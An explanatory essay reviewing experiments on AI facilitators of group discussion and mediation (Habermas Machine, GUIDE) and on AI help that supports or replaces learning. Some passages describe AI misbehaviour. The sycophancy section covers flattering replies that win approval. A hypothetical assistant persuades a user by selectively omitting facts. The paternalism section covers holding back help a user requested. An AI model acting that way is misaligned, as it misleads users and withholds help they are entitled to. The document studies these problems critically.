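Córdova and colleagues gave 138 groups of three a similar problem and got a different result. The groups had to choose one of three candidates for a professorship. Each candidate had ten attributes, rated average, good or exceptional. Everyone saw four of them, and each member also saw two that the others couldn't. The instructions defined the best candidate as the one with the most exceptional ratings. Candidate A had four, and the others had three each.

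A third of the groups had no facilitator, a third had a single AI facilitator that wrote to the whole group, and in the rest each member had a private one. Whenever somebody posted a message, GPT-5 scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how helpful they would be at that moment. If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote that intervention. If anyone posted in the meantime, the system discarded what it had written and started again.

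| Intervention | What raised its score | What the facilitator wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Several topics at once, or repeated points | The ratings mentioned so far for each candidate |
| Nudge | A member who had gone quiet or mentioned no specific attribute | A friendly request to that person |
| Devil's advocate | Quick agreement without objections | The case for a rival candidate |

The facilitator didn't know the ratings, so it couldn't work out the answer. But its instructions listed which attributes each member had information about (a private facilitator's list covered only its own member), so it could direct a question about funding to the person who could answer it. In the city experiment, GPT-4o didn't know who knew what. Every AI facilitator in this study had a list, so the results don't show how much the list helped.

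| Facilitator | Correct groups | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 46 | 32.6% | 20.9–47.0% |
| Private | 26 of 46 | 56.5% | 42.2–69.8% |
| Shared | 26 of 46 | 56.5% | 42.2–69.8% |

The odds of a correct decision were 2.69 times as high with either kind of facilitator as without one. The confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 6.28, so the true effect could be slight or very large. Private and shared facilitators tied exactly, but with 46 groups each, one could still be considerably better than the other.

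Participants liked the shared facilitator more, especially as something to collaborate with. Some with private facilitators objected that each member was getting different messages.

A decision counted as correct only if all three members voted for A, in which case each member earned a $1.50 bonus on top of a base payment of $2.80. Facilitated groups were much more likely to vote unanimously. A facilitator could therefore raise the score by persuading a third member to join a correct majority, even if nobody learned anything new.

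A breakdown of the results suggests that much of the gain came at this last stage. For each group, Córdova and colleagues counted how many members had seen enough by the end to know that A was best. The table shows how many of those groups then voted for A.

| Members who could tell that A was best | No facilitator | Private | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 8 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 5 |
| 1 | 5 of 20 | 12 of 27 | 7 of 18 |
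| 2 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 4 |
| 3 | 9 of 15 | 10 of 12 | 13 of 19 |

Groups with a shared facilitator ended up better informed. If they had turned that information into correct votes only as often as groups without a facilitator did, about 36 percent would have been right, 3 percentage points more than with no facilitator. The same calculation for private facilitators gives no gain. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from what groups did with their information. The calculation is rough because several cells contain only a handful of groups.

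The top row is odd because in 11 facilitated groups nobody had seen enough to identify A, yet six of those groups voted for A unanimously. A group that agrees more readily will sometimes agree on the right answer without good grounds. Comparing the number of unanimous *wrong* votes with and without a facilitator would help to distinguish better judgement from a greater readiness to agree.

### Why the two experiments disagree

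Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference in results. Based on the published percentages, the effect of GPT-4o on choosing the best city was somewhere between 23 points worse and 6 points better than no help, while the effect of the GPT-5 facilitators was between 7 and 41 points better. These ranges don't overlap, but the experiments differed in almost everything else.

| | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
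|---|---|---|
| Decision makers per group | 5 | 3 |
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| When it wrote | Every 90 seconds, and when asked | When an intervention scored above 70 |
| What it did | Drew people out and kept a tally | Summarised, nudged and argued for rivals |
| Starting preferences | Facts led everyone to the same wrong city | Facts led one member to each candidate |
| How to compare options | Left to the group | Count the exceptional ratings |
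| Pay | Flat | Bonus for a unanimous correct vote |
| Standard for a correct decision | Majority | Unanimity |

More sharing can't fully explain the better decisions. GPT-4o increased sharing without improving decisions, while the private facilitators improved decisions even though groups didn't share significantly more of the private facts about A.

The professorship task wasn't simply easier either, since groups without a facilitator succeeded about equally often in both experiments (31 and 33 percent). The bonus alone can't explain the gain, because groups without a facilitator could earn it too, but it may have given people a reason to act on the facilitator's prompts.

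Unanimity is plausibly part of the answer. In the city experiment, all members reported the same decision in 254 of the 281 groups, so a facilitator that helped people agree could add almost nothing. In the professorship experiment, helping people agree could turn a failure into a success.

Starting preferences probably also matter. When each member begins with a different favourite, somebody already has reasons to support the right candidate, and the group has to compare the options. In the city experiment, the group had to abandon a choice that everyone liked. A devil's advocate might have helped there, but GPT-4o's instructions didn't include that role. The clear rule for comparing candidates may also have made a summary more useful, because members could identify the best candidate from a complete list.

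The data can't separate these explanations from the effects of a newer model and better timing. A useful next experiment would test both facilitators on both tasks, with and without the bonus.

### The same agreement, different winners

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which groups of three discussed how to divide a budget among three charities, a question with no correct answer. After five minutes of discussion, each person proposed a division. The proposals determined how $7,200 of real money was divided among nine charities, and groups whose members agreed more had more influence on the result. Each group did this three times, with different charities and a different kind of facilitation each time.

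The first experiment, with 204 people, compared three AI models given the same simple instruction to help the group agree. The second, with 675 people, compared no facilitator with two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash. One version mainly summarised the discussion, while the other checked for a list of problems, such as low engagement, and responded to each with a question or prompt. It most often detected people agreeing without giving reasons or before the group had considered the alternatives.

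Neither version significantly increased agreement. Agreement had little room to rise, because the typical group already scored 91 out of 100 after the first round.

But the facilitators did change where the money went. On average, participants gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the problem-spotting facilitator than without one, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. Other charities gained, although nobody had told the facilitators to favour any cause. Parisi and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that the facilitators tended to repeat the splits participants proposed, including unusual ones. If one person suggests 70-20-10 and the facilitator writes it out for everybody, those numbers become a starting point for the discussion.

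This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by changing only whether the facilitator repeated the numbers. They also describe the analysis of individual charities as exploratory, because they hadn't chosen the sample size for it. The comparison with unfacilitated groups doesn't show that the facilitated decisions were worse, because the most talkative person may have steered the unfacilitated groups. But participants know that person is arguing for something, whereas they may assume the facilitator's summary is neutral.

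People preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. Yet the three members divided turns about as unequally as before and wrote slightly fewer messages in total. The summarising facilitator wrote an average of 186 words per discussion, more than all three people together (128). Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". The term may be too harsh, since a summary can get others to notice a quiet person's one comment even if that person doesn't write a second. Still, asking participants whether the discussion felt inclusive can't replace measuring who spoke and whose proposals the group took up.

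### Learning when to keep quiet

Designers usually write an AI facilitator's instructions by hand for one kind of meeting. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) had a language model write them from records of real discussions. They first collected 432 discussions from 144 groups of three. Each group debated a policy, negotiated over money and chose a charity, with an AI facilitator that followed expert-written instructions for each task. Their method, GUIDE, then built a list of rules, starting with an empty list.

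1. A language model reads some of the discussions, along with participants' feedback and the outcomes, and notes what seemed to help or harm.
2. A second step turns these notes into small changes to the list.
3. At selected points in other discussions, the old and new lists each produce a message or a decision to stay silent, and an AI judge picks the better one without knowing which list produced it.
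4. The system gives each rule credit or blame for the results, removes rules that keep doing harm, and repeats the process.

Because the lists are in plain English, people can read the rules and see which ones the facilitator relied on for a given message. The final list had 53 rules. Many specify when to stay out of a conversation, such as when people are exchanging messages quickly or one member has just asked another a question. Others favour asking one person a single question, and asking questions rather than suggesting sample figures that could anchor the group's decision. That last rule addresses the problem in the charity experiments. The system also learned what to do when somebody leaves mid-negotiation, which the expert instructions hadn't covered.

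The AI judge rated GUIDE's choice above the expert-instructed facilitator's in 61.4 percent of 736 decisions from discussions held out from training, counting ties as half. Its judgments agreed fairly well with those of human raters, but it assessed each decision separately, so the result doesn't measure how people would feel about a facilitator that kept choosing silence.

Liu and colleagues therefore tried GUIDE in 462 live discussions with 154 new groups.

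| Measure | Expert instructions | GUIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Friction and anger (1 to 5) | 1.60 | 1.42 |
| Comfort speaking (1 to 5) | 4.63 | 4.69 |
| Groups that agreed on a charity | 88.2% | 83.8% |
| Valid division of the money in the negotiation | 84.6% | 76.8% |
| Facilitator's words per discussion | 203 | 144 |

People reported less friction with a facilitator that wrote less, and members of the same group gave more similar accounts of how the discussion felt. The gain in comfort was tiny and barely significant. None of the declines in task outcomes was statistically significant, but the negotiation figures are compatible with a real drop of as much as 17 points. Liu and colleagues are therefore too confident in concluding from the lack of significance that GUIDE preserved task outcomes.

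The researchers also ran the two sets of discussions one after the other, with different people, and did not assign groups to facilitators at random. The second set of participants expected less from AI facilitators before they began. Because every group had a facilitator, the study can't show whether GUIDE is better than having no facilitator.

Some of what GUIDE learned could do harm in a hidden profile. It learned not to reopen agreements the group had already made, and it sometimes accepted a quick consensus that the AI judge would have questioned. This is sensible when three people are choosing a charity. But the library committee would happily agree on the bakery in the first minute, and a facilitator that respected that agreement would leave the bus, the roof and the lease unmentioned. A facilitator can learn to challenge such agreements only from discussions in which they led to bad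 decisions.

### Deliberately slowing a group down

Some systems look for conflicting beliefs in a group. The *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework* (2025) concerns what it calls a frictive state, in which collaborators lack common ground on something that matters to the task. Suppose Ines believes the mill's roof is new, Omar has seen evidence that it leaks, and they keep planning without noticing the conflict. The framework trains a language model to slow the conversation down at such points and prompt people to re-examine their beliefs against the evidence. The model can do this without taking a side, for example by asking, "What do we know about the roof, and when did someone last check it?"

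*Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (2025) applies the same idea to an agent that joins a conversation among several collaborators. Its definition of a frictive state requires two people to hold contradictory beliefs about the same claim. To detect this, the agent has to track what each person believes about the claims that matter, which is much less than a full model of each person. But the agent would miss the library committee's problem, because the three members don't contradict each other about anything. The devil's advocate suits them better because quick agreement triggers it.

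*ProACT* (2026) describes a more general system, based partly on theories of common ground. It reads the conversation with speakers' names and checks every turn for signs of a breakdown, such as a forgotten constraint, an ambiguous goal, a vague plan or an argument that keeps repeating itself. If it finds one that needs attention, it chooses a response designed for that kind of problem. Otherwise it stays silent. Forgotten constraints are a good target for software because the evidence is in the transcript. If a committee set a budget on Monday and is discussing something more expensive on Thursday, the system can detect the conflict without guessing what anybody is thinking.

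An AI system can also broaden a discussion by adding missing arguments. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports two randomised experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 people, in which groups discussed for ten minutes whether healthcare should use AI. After two, five and eight minutes, a program called ArgumentBot added an argument that nobody had made yet. Groups with the bot covered a broader range of arguments, even when its name identified it as an AI.

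ArgumentBot has to track which arguments have come up, but not who made them. Unlike a facilitator in the strict sense, it also contributes content of its own. That works for a public question whose main arguments are already known, but it couldn't have told the library committee about the lease, because only Petra knew about it.

### Mediating disagreements over values

The best-known attempt to help with disagreements over values is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with 5,734 people in Britain on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. In practice, they use "common ground" to mean a statement that everyone in a group can endorse, not the shared knowledge that conversation partners rely on.

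Members of a small group, usually five people, each write a short opinion in private. One language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, based on what that person wrote. The system then combines the predicted rankings, much as in an election, and returns the winner. The members criticise it in private, and the system repeats the process with their criticisms to produce a revised statement. (In the study, members saw several of the best drafts and ranked them themselves.)

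Suppose the library committee used such a system, and it drafted three statements: choose the bakery (B), choose the mill (M), or choose the mill only if the council pays half the rent (C).

| | Predicted ranking |
|---|---|
| Ines | B, C, M |
| Omar | M, C, B |
| Petra | C, M, B |

Each statement is one person's first choice, so counting first choices gives a three-way tie. In head-to-head contests, C beats B two to one because Omar and Petra prefer it, and beats M two to one because Ines and Petra prefer it. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which therefore picks C.

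The system needs to model each member only well enough to predict how that person would rank some statements. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election, which used these predicted rankings, contributed most to people's support for the statements. The predictions came from a small, old model trained on people's actual rankings, and they were more accurate than those of a much larger general model without that training.

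To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers trained one member of each of 75 groups to mediate and promised them a bonus for good statements. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56 percent of the time. About two thirds of the time, they preferred the statement the machine had revised in response to their criticisms to its original version. Groups were less divided after using the machine, but not after only reading each other's opinions.

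Convergence isn't necessarily a good result, though. The members never talk to each other, which protects them from social pressure but gives them no chance to build trust or ask what somebody meant. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, acknowledges that a policy people agreed to on paper may fail if they don't trust each other. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* likewise argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation.

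Other critics object to the goal itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, and that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. According to the same paper, Nicolás Palomo Hernández, who studied the Habermas Machine in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, holds that choosing what to optimise, which data to train on and how to combine opinions already involves taking a view of what deliberation is for.

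### How a mediator can steer

In the library example, a small error could change the result. Suppose the system wrongly predicts that Petra would rank the statements M, C, B. M now beats C by two to one and still beats B, so the committee receives a different statement although nobody's opinion has changed. If the system predicts some people's views less accurately, perhaps because they write in a dialect or have trouble expressing themselves, these errors will affect them most.

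The first model can also influence the result, because a statement it never drafts can't win. The 2024 study checked that no two drafts were identical, but did nothing else to ensure that they covered the group's range of opinion. The rule for combining rankings also affects the result. An earlier version of the system could maximise average approval or consider only the most dissatisfied member, and each rule reflects a different idea of fairness.

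There is fairly reassuring evidence that the Habermas Machine did not steer people. The 2024 study found that bias in the AI did not explain the shifts in people's opinions. The first statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, and after the round of criticism, the machine gave minority views more than their proportional weight. Participants could also criticise and vote on the statements, a check that was missing when the charity facilitators repeated one person's figures. This check is weaker if participants want none of the statements on offer or don't notice what is missing from them.

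Both checks get harder with larger groups. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had language models summarise 1,000 opinions on each of two questions. Every model covered the views of people who considered themselves in the minority less well than everyone else's. No participant could read all 1,000 opinions to find out what the summary had left out. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing a group of that size into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then combining the tables in stages, though they have yet to show that this works. People at a table could check its statement against ten opinions, and others could inspect each later stage.

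They also suggest showing people the system's predictions about them, so that Petra could correct her predicted ranking before it counted, and asking her when the system is unsure. Both take more of her time. *Habermolt* (2026) instead has AI representatives deliberate for people. It argues that people's limited attention is now the main bottleneck, since they must read, write and come back as a discussion develops. A representative that misjudges Petra could misstate her view throughout a debate she never sees.

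*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) recommends a more modest role for AI, which is to discover agreement among positions people have already stated rather than generate a consensus. For example, a system could show the committee that all three members independently wrote that they wanted a long lease. This makes steering easier to spot, because members can compare the claim with what they wrote. However, the system can still steer by choosing which agreements to display, and it can't offer a compromise nobody has thought of, such as taking the mill only if the council pays half the rent.

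## Supporting a person's reasoning or replacing it

Mara, a mathematician, is finishing a paper and needs a proof of the standard fact that the first n odd numbers add up to n² (1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16). She asks an AI system to write it. Leo, a first-year student, has the same proof as homework and types the same request. Both get the same correct answer. The formula holds for n = 1. If it holds for the first n odd numbers, adding the next one, 2n + 1, gives n² + 2n + 1, which is (n + 1)², so it also holds for n + 1.

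Most people would say that the system helped Mara with her work and did Leo's for him. Help *replaces* a piece of reasoning when someone adopts the result without doing that reasoning. It *supports* that reasoning when the person still does it, but better or with less wasted effort. One reply can do both. For example, the hint "try adding the next odd number" would replace Leo's search for a method but leave him the algebra to do.

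By this definition, the system replaced the same reasoning for Mara as for Leo, but the replacement matters only for Leo. So replacement can't be bad in itself, and something else must explain the difference.

### Three tests and three cases

The authorship test depends on who produced the steps. Applying it takes only a log of the conversation, but it gives the same result for Mara and Leo. *Revising Bloom's Taxonomy for Dual-Mode Cognition in Human-AI Systems* (Ayodele, Obayiuwana and colleagues, 2026) builds on the work of the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers to argue that once people rely on an AI system much as they rely on their own memory, asking which of the two had a thought is as arbitrary as asking which part of the brain had it. That may be true of Mara at her desk, but it doesn't help Leo, who will sit his exam without the system.

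The defence test is whether the person could justify the result. If a colleague asks why the proof adds 2n + 1, Mara can answer at once, and Leo may not be able to. The test therefore matches the intuition about both of them. But Leo could memorise the explanation and still not know how to begin the next proof.

The independence test is whether the person can later do more without help. For example, a week later Leo could try to prove on his own that the first n even numbers add up to n(n + 1). Ayodele and colleagues favour this test, and call it "fluent incompetence" when a student can't eventually work without AI in situations where they have to, however good the assisted work looks.

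Dev wrongly thinks his old boiler is cheaper to run than a heat pump. An assistant has modelled his distrust of salespeople and his admiration for a certain engineer. It persuades him by quoting the engineer, adding three true facts and leaving out an awkward one about installation.

| Test | Mara | Leo | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship: who produced the steps? | The system | The system | The system chose the premises, and Dev drew the conclusion |
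| Defence: could the person justify the result? | Yes | Probably not | Only until someone raises the fact it left out |
| Independence: can the person do more later? | No, but she could already do it | Less than if he had worked on it himself | No |

Dev now believes something true, but by all three tests there is still something wrong with how the assistant persuaded him. The problem is clearer than any of those tests makes it if we ask whether the same approach would have worked had the claim been false. A quotation from his favourite engineer probably would have persuaded him anyway, so his belief is only as reliable as the system that produced it. If the assistant had given him the running costs and let him enter his own gas bill, it would have been much harder to convince him of a false claim.

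Authorship alone does little to show whether an AI supported a person's reasoning or replaced it. The defence test seems right for anyone who has to answer for a result, as Mara does when she signs her paper, and the independence test is right for anyone who wants to learn the skill.

### What a partner needs to know to apply them

To apply the defence test, a partner has to know what the person understands, which it can often learn by asking one question. The independence test is harder to apply because the partner has to know which skill is at stake, whether the person wants it, and how the help will affect it. For Leo the skill is proof by induction, so the partner can freely fix his formatting. A physics student who needs the same formula once may want to practise the physics and skip the proof.

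A simple formula puts these together:

value of help = benefit now + w × change in what the person can later do alone

Here w is how much the person cares about the skill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full proof is worth 10 now and changes later ability by −4, while a hint is worth 6 now and changes later ability by +3. The full proof is better when 10 − 4w > 6 + 3w, that is, when w is below about 0.57. Mara's w for this proof is close to zero, so she should get the full proof.

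Leo's case is harder. At midnight before the deadline he might say that his w is zero, and in June, before the exam, he might wish he had said 1. A system that asks him at midnight whether he liked the answer will learn only about the first term of the formula. To learn about the second, it has to look at how people do later, when they no longer have help.

### What happens when the AI goes away

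*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) measured this with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost, pupils in about fifty classrooms had four 90-minute sessions covering roughly 15 percent of the semester's mathematics. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another also had an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, and a third had a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints and drew on guidance from teachers. All the pupils then took an exam without AI.

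| Compared with pupils who had no AI | Practice grades | Exam grades |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor with hints | 127% higher | About the same |

The tutor prevented the harm, but its large advantage in practice had disappeared by the exam. A school that looked only at practice grades would have judged both systems successful. Pupils who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton. GPT-4 is an old model, but pupils could copy just as easily from a newer one that made fewer mistakes.

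The effect can appear within 15 minutes. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 adults recruited online. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar, with the solution to each problem already in its prompt, so they could get the solution by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning for the last three problems. Cohen's d in the table, like Hedges' g, measures the gap in units of the spread of individual scores.

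| Task | People analysed | Correct, AI removed | Correct, never had AI | d | Skipped, AI removed | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% |

The first result is probably an overestimate. To exclude people who couldn't do fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, but AI users could pass that check with the AI's answers. The second experiment screened people before they had access to the AI, and the gap shrank to less than half its earlier size. The difference in how often people skipped problems in that experiment was small enough to be due to chance.

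Liu and colleagues think that instant answers make unaided work feel harder and stop people from finding out what they can do. Some of the gap in scores may also be due to practice, since the other group had just done up to a dozen problems by themselves. Payment didn't depend on getting anything right. The experiments show a real short-term harm, but nobody checked whether it lasted until the next day.

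How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61 percent said they mainly asked for answers, and they scored 65 percent on the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification scored 76 percent, almost the same as people who never had AI (77 percent), and those who ignored the AI scored 89 percent. The groups had similar scores beforehand, but people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have been more determined to begin with.

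Programmers show the same pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), two Anthropic researchers had 52 mostly junior engineers learn an unfamiliar Python library, with or without an AI assistant. Those with AI didn't finish significantly faster, and they scored 17 percent lower on a quiz afterwards. Engineer's Codex gives the effect size as 0.74, with the widest gap on debugging questions. InfoQ (2026) reports that people who asked the AI conceptual questions scored 65 percent or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 percent. These subgroups were tiny, since each half of the experiment had only 26 people.

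### Fifty-two studies out of 1,686

Good evidence of this kind is rare. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues that Stanford University published in November, found that only 52 of 1,686 papers on AI in education met its standard for strong causal evidence. Of those 52, 42 concerned tools that students use. Many of the 52 are preprints, and most of the new ones studied college students. None can show whether students' gains last beyond the short term.

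The review finds that AI looks better for learning when students use it to understand something than when they use it to produce work, though neither use has consistent effects. In one of the more encouraging experiments it covers, Contractor and Reyes had 211 American undergraduates study an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay about it. Those with generative AI knew more than those with traditional resources, both straight away and a week later. The gains lasted better among students who used the AI for explanations than among those who used it to draft the essay. Walker and colleagues suspect that this difference in use explains why the Turkish pupils did worse with an ordinary chatbot and these students did better. They add that nobody has shown this, because no one assigned the students to one use or the other.

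The rest of the literature is much more positive and much less trustworthy. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports that Patrick O'Neill, a community college professor, audited 14 of the 39 and found serious flaws, including references that don't exist. Some of the underlying studies couldn't have measured the effect of AI. One compared nursing students who had no study sessions with others who studied for three hours a week with an instructor using AI.

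The longer studies lack random assignment. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) followed a mathematics platform for eleven quarters after the release of ChatGPT. Students came to spend less time on text problems, which they could easily paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs. They also did worse on the text problems relative to the graph problems in supervised tests. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a 30-month study of 26,811 Chinese secondary students, in which homework scores rose and closed-book exam scores fell after students adopted AI. It also cites an experiment that found immediate benefits from assistance and no later loss of skill. The harm seems real for schoolwork that students can have AI do entirely, but it is much less certain in other cases.

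### Hints, questions and trade-offs

Holding back the answer, the obvious remedy, did no harm in Turkey but led to lower test scores in *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback* (2026). In that study, GPT-5 commented on the work of 199 American college students who were learning when pictures help a text. Half got the correct answer and an explanation immediately, while the other half first got encouragement, prompts and hints. The students who got the answer later scored lower on the test afterwards, even though they felt more encouraged and more independent, put in more mental effort and resubmitted their work more often.

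Walker and colleagues point out that the Turkish tutor relied on guidance from teachers and withheld answers, while the other system wrote its own hints and eventually revealed the answer. The gap in the student's knowledge may matter as much. A hint is enough for Leo if he has only forgotten to add the next term, but if he has never seen a proof by induction, he needs a worked example. Hints demand extra effort, which is useful only when the student can work out what is missing.

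Rules about when people get help have also had mixed results. The Stanford review describes one experiment that made students attempt a task before using AI, and another that offered help when students seemed to be struggling instead of when they asked. Neither improved learning significantly. Delaying feedback improved adults' code in one study and made no difference to German pupils' writing in another. University students in Spain got better reading scores when a system decided whether and when each of them could use AI than when they had unlimited access, but no better than when they had no AI. American middle-school pupils gained from an AI tutor on the material they practised, provided the software made them answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on.

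A partner can choose what someone works on next instead of limiting the answers it gives. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. All the students had the same lessons and the same chatbot, which avoided giving answers until a student had made a serious effort. Half worked through a fixed series of problems from easy to hard. For the others, an algorithm chose each problem's difficulty from four levels.

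The algorithm estimates where a student starts, how far they could get and how fast they learn. After each problem, a language model estimates how many serious attempts the student made and rates the quality of their conversation with the chatbot. Reformatting a line of code doesn't count as a serious attempt, and repeatedly writing "Please tell me the answer" is treated differently from asking how two commands differ. The algorithm then revises its estimates, simulates many possible series of problems, and assigns the first problem from the best series. Ordinary knowledge tracing would have failed because students rarely write correct code on the first try, so its estimates would have shown that they never learned anything.

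Among the 770 students analysed, those given adaptive problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam without AI than those given fixed ones. Chung and colleagues say that by some estimates this equals six to nine months of schooling, which seems generous for a five-month course. Beginners gained most. The trial can't show how much the chat signals contributed, since the researchers compared versions with and without them only in simulations. But it is unusually good evidence that modelling a learner helps, because everyone had the same chatbot and the students given adaptive problems still did better without AI.

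For open-ended work, a partner can hold back its verdict and lay out trade-offs. *FlexMind* (Yang, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for designers that shows what could go wrong with an idea, suggests fixes, and then shows what could go wrong with those fixes. Someone who wants to clean laundry with less water might pick lemon spray, learn that it may leave dirt behind, and consider shaking the dirt loose with ultrasound. Users can add their own concerns at any point. In an experiment with 20 professionals, people explored ideas more deeply with the tool than with a version of ChatGPT, and experts rated the results higher.

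This tool replaces much of the designer's reasoning by the authorship test, since it writes most of the objections itself. It probably does well on the defence test, because a designer who has worked through the objections can answer them. The independence test is whether she would spot more flaws in her next idea on her own after using the tool, and a comparison of ideas produced with the tool can't measure that.

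People also need a chance to learn about the partner, and a single average over a session hides this learning. Berger and colleagues re-examined experiments on AI advice and found that only three of the ten with feedback had tracked how people's use of the advice changed over time. In three experiments for which they had answer-by-answer data, people learned to follow a more accurate AI only when they had informative signals.

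### Flattery

Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI system to tell people what they want to hear. A sycophantic system may still model its user very well. Suppose Leo proudly submits a proof with a gap in it. To flatter him effectively, the system has to model his pride in the proof. Its mistake is trying to increase his approval of the reply instead of his understanding of the proof. In the formula above, it has set w to zero and replaced the benefit with his rating of the reply.

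An AI's replies can win a person's approval without helping them. Approval is still a tempting measure because the two often go together. In the experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people discussed personal conflicts with AI models. Those who got flattering replies became surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again, so a company that trained its models on those reactions would get more flattery.

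In a 2026 experiment included in the Stanford review, 134 university students discussed social dilemmas with an AI companion or wrote about them in a journal every day for two weeks. One companion affirmed what they said, one asked empathic questions and one gave general support. The affirming companion improved positive mood the most, while the one that asked questions reduced negative feelings the most and brought the widest range of social and emotional benefits. All three raised students' social confidence by similar amounts. Affirming someone isn't always flattery, but a designer who measured only positive mood would have picked the affirming companion over the one with broader benefits.

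Even without praise, students can feel good about help that doesn't improve their learning. The students who got hints before answers felt more encouraged but learned less. Walker and colleagues list several studies in which undergraduates found work with AI more pleasant or less demanding but learned no more from it. Satisfaction ratings therefore can't replace a check of understanding. An AI could check Leo's understanding simply by asking him to prove the formula for even numbers before telling him how well he is doing.

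### Better stories that are more alike

Help that benefits an individual can still harm a group. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (Mikeda, 2026) reviews experiments in which AI made individual work better and collective work more uniform. In one, by Doshi and Hauser, readers rated stories written with AI as more creative, but the stories were more alike. In another, people who brainstormed with ChatGPT produced ideas that resembled one another, and felt responsible for 48 percent of their ideas, compared with 64 percent for people who didn't use it. In a third, essays by people added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as essays by GPT-4. Because that study compared people with a machine, it is weaker evidence about people who work with one.

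An assistant can reduce the variety of a group's ideas even when everyone acts sensibly. Suppose 20 students each choose an essay topic from 100 reasonable ones. If they choose at random, the class will cover about 18 topics. If an assistant offers every student the same five excellent topics and each picks one, the class will cover five at most. Every student may have a better topic, but none of them can see that the class covers fewer.

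Mikeda attributes this to regular users getting a lot of practice at steering an AI system and very little at judging whether the result is original. She presents this explanation as a framework for others to test. A model of the individual user doesn't help the assistant avoid unoriginal suggestions, because originality depends on what everyone else has written. The assistant could know all 20 students perfectly and still suggest the same topic to each of them. To avoid this, it would have to keep track of what it has already suggested, or ask for a student's own ideas before offering any. Mikeda suggests showing people how their work compares with what the AI typically produces.

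### What developers say they want

Several developers now say that their systems should strengthen people's thinking. Thinking Machines' *The Future Worth Building Is Human* gives the company's mission as AI that "extends human will and judgment" and says AI should work with people, "not in their stead". The company still supports delegating whatever a machine can do reliably alone. It objects that the usual measure of AI systems, how long a software task they can complete by themselves, leaves out what people and machines achieve together. But it leaves each organisation to decide whether its people's judgement has improved, and offers no measure like the exams in Turkey or Taipei. The company also has a commercial reason for its view, since it makes tools for customising models.

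Anthropic gives a safety reason in its account of the trial with programmers, arguing that people will still need the skill to catch errors and oversee AI where the stakes are high. On this view, Mara's ability to check a proof matters to others as well as to her.

In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists human agency and care among five values and bases them on faithfulness to what people intend. It says a person's instructions are normally the best guide to what they value. The word "normally" leaves open what a model should do when Leo writes "just give me the proof" at midnight.

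### Is it paternalistic to hold back?

Paternalism means overriding someone's choice for their own good. Leo is an adult and has said what he wants. He may have mastered induction last year, or have a sick child and three other deadlines, and the system has no information about any of this. If it responds by asking what he has tried, it puts its guess about his interests above his stated wish, and Mara would find the same question insulting. The guess may also be wrong about what would help, as it was for the students who learned less from hints.

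This objection seems right against a rule that every user must struggle first, but it has less force when the user has asked the system to hold back. If Leo told the system in September to make him do his own proofs, it follows his instruction by giving him a hint in November instead of the full proof. He can still change his mind, and the system can ask, "You asked me to hold back in this course. Do you want the full proof anyway?" This respects both his September instruction and his midnight request, and leaves the decision to him.

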